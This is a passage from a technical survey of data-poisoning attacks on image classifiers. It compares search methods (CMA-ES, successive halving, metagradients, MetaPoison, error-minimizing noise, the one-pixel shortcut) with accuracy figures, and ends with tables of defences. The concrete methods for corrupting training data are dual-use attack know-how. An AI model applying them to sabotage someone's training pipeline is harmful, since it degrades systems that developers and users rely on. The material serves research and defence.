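Σ is the full initial covariance, σ²*C*. The first term keeps the initial sampling distribution from being too narrow in any direction, and α is 0.1 when every variable runs from 0 to 1. The Python library *cmaes* (2024) includes a function for this method.

A search that has scored 3,500 corruption patterns on a small network could use the best 350 to start a search on a larger one. This setup requires no new training runs. Some of the 350 would have scored well only by luck, but averaging them reduces the effect on the new search's starting centre.

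Nomura and colleagues report that their method converged faster than ordinary CMA-ES and several other methods when tuning machine-learning settings. In tests with two variables, the benefit shrank as they moved the earlier problem's optimum away from the new one's, and the method performed poorly when the problems were too different. A pattern for handwritten digits might therefore be a bad starting point for photographs, where the useful pixel positions may be elsewhere.

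### Smaller networks and less data

Training a proxy network for each candidate reduces the time per run, and the searcher trains the real target only at the end. Chaudhury and Yamasaki's proxies did not always need much less computation than their targets. Judging by its layer sizes, their proxy for colour images takes about 40 million multiplications per image, about the same as ResNet-20, one of the targets. The wider ResNet-18 often used on CIFAR-10 takes about 14 times as many. Most of the time saved in their search probably came from training on a small subset of the images.

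Corrupted data that works on a proxy may do less damage to other models. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, using two linear classifiers and a small neural network for spam and malware detection. Corrupted examples made for one linear classifier harmed both about equally, but had less effect on the neural network. Examples made for the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. The most complex proxy is therefore not necessarily the best, and it makes sense to test the final patterns on several kinds of network.

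Training time falls in proportion to the amount of data if the number of passes stays the same. But a network trained on a few thousand images may overfit even when the data is clean, which makes it harder to measure how much harm the corruption does. A small subset also contains less information about which pixels are unusual for each class.

### Stopping bad candidates early

Successive halving gives every candidate a short training run and continues only the best ones. Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar popularised it for tuning machine-learning settings in 2016. For example, a searcher could train 27 candidates for one pass through the data, continue the best nine to three passes, the best three to nine passes, and the winner to 27. This takes

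27 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 18 = 81 passes,

compared with 729 for training all 27 candidates in full. Hyperband, a later method that runs successive halving with several different starting lengths, was more than ten times faster than competing methods on some tuning problems.

CMA-ES would save less computation, because it needs a reliable ranking of the better half of the population. With 15 candidates, the program could train all of them for a third of the usual time, stop the worst eight, and finish training the other seven. This would reduce computation by 36 percent.

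Ranking patterns early in training carries the risk that the final ranking will differ. In Chaudhury's experiments, accuracy on clean images often rose before it fell, so a very harmful pattern could look harmless after one pass. A pattern can also look harmful just because the network has learned it sooner. This error may matter less, since *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) links early learning to final damage. Training a few dozen patterns in full first would show how well their early scores predict the final ones.

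### Continuing from a shared checkpoint

Another way to shorten training is to start every candidate from the same checkpoint of a partly trained network, as in the backdoor search described earlier. If ordinary training takes 100 passes and continuing from the checkpoint takes five, each evaluation needs one-twentieth as much training. This also removes differences caused by random starting parameters, so it may reduce noise.

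This may work for marked pixels, because they can damage a network that has already learned the task. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then continued training it on images with one marked pixel, and it ended up generalizing badly. This result was not obvious in advance, since a network that already recognizes shapes can classify the marked images correctly, so its loss is low and further training might not teach it the marker.

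Briefly continuing training from a checkpoint may still measure how easily a pattern displaces what the network already knows, rather than how well it prevents the network from learning shapes in the first place. A pattern could also exploit a weakness specific to that checkpoint. Using several checkpoints from different stages of training makes this less likely but takes more computation.

### Persistent evolution strategies

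A score taken after briefly continuing training is biased if the damage builds up slowly. Persistent evolution strategies, which Paul Vicol, Luke Metz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein introduced in 2021, remove this bias while still updating the search after each short stretch of training.

In a simplified example, training has 20 stretches, and each adds θ, the brightness of a marker, to the network's clean loss. The final loss is 20θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is 20. A search that changes θ for only the last stretch measures a gradient of 1, which leaves out the effect of θ in the other 19 stretches.

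In a persistent evolution strategy, each candidate keeps its own network from one stretch to the next. In stretch *t*, the program adds a new random number ε_t to θ. It then multiplies the loss by the sum of all the random changes so far:

gradient estimate = average of (ε₁ + … + ε_t) × *L*_t / σ²,

where *L*_t is the loss after that stretch and σ is the standard deviation of the random changes. In the example, the final loss is 20θ + ε₁ + … + ε₂₀. Each of the 20 changes contributes 1 to the average, so the estimate has the correct expected value of 20.

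The search can now update θ 20 times during one complete training run, but in this example random variation in the final loss adds about 4.5 times as much error to the estimate as it would if each candidate kept one random change for the whole run. The data also changes during training, so θ must move slowly for the result to apply to a fixed pattern. The method estimates a gradient for ordinary gradient steps, so it replaces CMA-ES rather than speeding it up.

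### Getting more information from each run

Training takes most of the time, so extra measurements on the finished network add little. Chaudhury and Yamasaki's discriminator adds a second signal to the fitness, but it requires training another classifier for each candidate. Measuring how strongly the network relies on the corruption takes less computation. Wu and colleagues did this by moving each perturbation to a different image and checking whether the network predicted the class that went with the perturbation. With their one-pixel marker, the network did so 72 percent of the time.

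An extra signal helps only if it separates good candidates from bad ones. This one might not, because Chaudhury's networks followed random and evolved markers almost equally often, even though the evolved markers did much more damage on MNIST. Researchers can check this on existing training runs before adding the signal to the fitness function.

### Differentiating through training

All of these methods still assume that the objective has no usable gradient. This is true for a pixel's position but not for its brightness, as a network with one parameter shows.

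Suppose training minimizes ½(*w* − *x*)², where *w* is the parameter and *x* is a value in the training data that the attacker controls. The clean loss is ½(*w* − 1)², which does not contain *x*. Training starts at *w* = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, so after *T* steps

*w* = (1 − 0.9^T)*x*.

With *x* = 2 and two steps, *w* is 0.38 and the gradient of the clean loss with respect to *x* is (0.38 − 1) × 0.19 = −0.12. The corrupted value affects the clean loss through training, and we can calculate that effect exactly with the chain rule.

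This example also shows why short training can mislead a search. A larger *x* reduces the clean loss after two steps, but after complete training, *w* reaches 2, the gradient is +1, and a larger *x* increases the loss. A search that stopped training after two steps would move *x* in the wrong direction.

This calculation requires the network's parameters at every training step, and storing them all would take too much memory for a real network. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead reconstruct them by running the training updates backwards. At each step, their program adds that step's contribution to the gradient and then undoes the update. The computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, and they used only 60 to 200.

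The attack adds a few examples with wrong labels and adjusts their features to do as much harm as possible. For a linear classifier trained on 1,000 digits, adding fewer than 6 percent corrupted examples almost doubled the error rate, a much larger increase than random wrong labels caused. In spam filters trained on 100 emails, controlling 15 percent of the data raised the error rate to about 30 percent for linear classifiers and 25 percent for a small neural network. These models are tiny by current standards, but the experiments showed that the gradient is usable.

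MetaPoison, published in 2020 by W. Ronny Huang and colleagues, made the calculation practical for larger networks by simulating only two training steps ahead. It averages over 24 networks at different stages of training so that the corruption isn't fitted to just one stage. With 60 rounds of updates, each corrupted image requires 5,760 forward and backward passes. For 500 images, this takes about as much computation as 58 passes through CIFAR-10, plus the initial training of the 24 networks. The attack aims to make a newly trained network misclassify one chosen photograph, which is easier than ruining its overall accuracy.

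A usable gradient doesn't guarantee an effective attack. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied MetaPoison's idea of using networks from different stages of training to attack an automatic search for network designs. The optimized images did less harm than randomly changing labels.

### Metagradients

In 2025, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues extended this approach to whole training runs in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. A metagradient is the gradient of a trained network's final performance with respect to choices made before training, such as the pixel values of the training images. Their program saves the network's state at a few points and repeats short stretches of training to recover the states in between. For 1,000 training steps, it could store about 30 states and repeat each step about three times.

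Using metagradients to alter 2.5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images lowered accuracy on clean images from 92 to 78 percent, while the best earlier attack tested lowered it by less than one point. The altered images contain about 3.8 million pixel values. Measuring the effect of each value separately would take a training run per value, and CMA-ES could not learn a covariance matrix for that many variables. One metagradient gives the effect of every value and takes a few times the computation of a single training run.

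The method requires full knowledge of the training program and training that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Ordinary training often does not, so the researchers adjusted the network and its settings to make training smoother. The resulting corruption may work less well on a developer's unmodified training program.

These results remove the main reason for using CMA-ES to choose pixel values. An attacker can also decide which pixels to change by computing the gradient for every pixel and choosing those with the largest effect, although a gradient describes small changes and may be a poor guide to changing a pixel from black to white. CMA-ES is still useful when the training program is closed, or when the corruption involves discrete choices that have no good continuous version.

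### Unlearnable examples

Training a single network can also be enough to create effective corruption. Hanxun Huang and colleagues did this in 2021 to protect people's photographs from being used without permission. Their unlearnable examples contain faint noise that prevents a network from learning much about the images.

A corruption search normally tries to maximize the clean loss after training. Huang's method instead minimizes the training loss over both the network's parameters θ and the noise δ:

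min over θ and δ of the average of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), with no pixel change larger than ε.

The program alternates between training the network briefly on the noisy images and holding the network fixed while it changes the noise to reduce the loss further. The noise soon makes every image easy to classify, so the network learns the noise and ignores the content. Both steps use ordinary gradients, and no candidate needs its own training run.

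Wu and colleagues created this error-minimizing noise for CIFAR-10 in about half an hour, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 19.6 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with 94.0 percent after normal training. The same noise was less effective on other networks, which reached 24 to 28 percent.

Weaker noise often fails. In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues found that a VGG16 network still reached 87 percent accuracy when the noise was limited to 3 brightness steps and 83 percent at 5, but only 27 percent at 8.

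A paper by He and colleagues uses the same alternating approach, but to create noise that leaves a network's accuracy fairly close to normal while making it easier to fool later. With the noise limited to 3 brightness steps, a ResNet-18 lost 5 points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy under a simple adversarial attack fell from 60 to 24 percent. A developer who tests only ordinary accuracy could easily miss the second drop.

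### The one-pixel shortcut

Wu and colleagues found that they could choose harmful pixels without any network at all. For each class, they try all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image and eight extreme colours, such as black, white and pure red. That gives 8,192 options, and each one receives the score

average of *D* / variance of *D*,

where *D* is the difference between the new colour and the original colour at that position, calculated for every image in the class. A high score means that the new pixel stands out strongly and by a similar amount in every image. For example, an average difference of 1.8 with a variance of 0.1 scores 18, while a larger difference of 2.4 with a variance of 0.4 scores only 6.

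The table compares this method with the CMA-ES search on CIFAR-10, using one pixel per class.

| | CMA-ES search | One-pixel shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Network tested | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Accuracy with clean training images | 78.5% | 94.0% |
| Accuracy with chosen pixels | 33.3% | 15.6% |
| Accuracy with random pixels | Not reported | 50.7 ± 11.3% |
| Networks trained during the search | One or more per candidate | None |
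| Time | Not reported | About 30 seconds |

CMA-ES needs roughly 5,000 evaluations to learn a covariance matrix for these patterns, which would take 83 hours at one minute each. With the fastest CIFAR-10 training program, they would take 2.5 hours, still 300 times as long as the shortcut.

The accuracy figures come from different networks and training settings, so they do not prove that the shortcut finds better pixels. But the shortcut has the stronger evidence on CIFAR-10, because Wu and colleagues compared it with ten random patterns and found that it lowered accuracy by 35 points more than the average random pattern. It also worked on networks with 0.4 to 146 million parameters, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent.

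Both position and colour matter. When Wu and colleagues kept the chosen positions but used random colours, accuracy was 46 percent, and when they kept a fixed colour for each class but varied the positions, it was 85 percent. Using 1 percent of the images to choose the pixels gave an accuracy of 33 percent, so a small sample is enough to find a harmful pattern, though not the most harmful one.

The corruption still worked when Wu and colleagues trained their convolutional networks using SGD with momentum for 200 passes, until training accuracy was near 100 percent, despite the earlier finding that SGD resists marked pixels. This supports the suspicion that some of Chaudhury's SGD networks did better because they had learned more slowly.

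Anyone who wants to use CMA-ES could start it from the shortcut's pattern. Any further drop in accuracy, confirmed with repeated training runs, would show what the compute-intensive search adds.

### Defences

Wu and colleagues tested several training methods that might protect a network. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, Cutout covers a random square, and RandAugment applies random distortions and colour changes. They also tried adversarial training, described earlier. The table shows ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

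| Training method | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | One-pixel shortcut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0 | 19.6 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Mixup | 94.8 | 38.2 | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Cutout | 94.8 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 24.4 |
| RandAugment | 94.9 | 51.7 | 71.2 | 39.6 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.9 | 36.3 | 79.7 | 33.9 |
| Adversarial training | 82.7 | 83.0 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 85.5 | 85.1 | 44.9 | 46.2 |

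Adversarial training removes the effect of the faint noise because it changes every pixel by about as much as the noise does. It does nothing against the single pixel, which differs from the original by far more than adversarial training permits. Cutout often covers the pixel but leaves most of the noise in place. None of the methods restored normal accuracy when the images contained both kinds of corruption.

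Another form of adversarial training limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. With a large enough limit, it raised accuracy under the one-pixel attack to 73.7 percent, about the same as with clean training data. But that limit also reduced accuracy on clean data from 94 to 73 percent, which few developers would accept.

Marking more pixels weakens the defences. With four marked pixels per image, accuracy fell from 62 to 20 percent under Cutout and from 71 to 34 percent under RandAugment. The marks were also easier to see.

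A simple check of the data may work better than changing the training method. The one-pixel shortcut gives every image in a class exactly the same colour at one position, which almost never happens in natural photographs. A developer can find pixels that don't vary within a class and replace each with the average of its neighbours. An attacker could avoid this check by varying the colour slightly, but a small set of trusted, clean test images would still reveal the loss of accuracy.

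### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it is useful | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness surrogate | Tens of variables, few machines and fairly reliable scores | Noise hides whether its predictions are good |
| Warm start | Results from a similar problem are available | The best patterns are in a different region |
| Proxy network or less data | Full training is slow, but the final patterns can be retested | The patterns work only on the proxy |
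| Successive halving | Early scores predict final ones | It discards patterns whose damage appears late |
| Shared checkpoint | A short continuation is enough to show the damage | The patterns exploit one particular network |
| Persistent evolution strategy | The variables are continuous and training is long | Noisy gradient estimates |
| Extra signal in the fitness | Finished networks are cheap to measure | The signal does not separate good patterns from bad ones |
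| Differentiating through training | The attacker knows the training program and can change pixel values continuously | The gradient is unreliable if training is not smooth |
| Error-minimizing noise | The attacker can alter every image slightly | Adversarial training removes the effect |
| One-pixel shortcut | The attacker can mark every image in a class | Data checks, Cutout and RandAugment |
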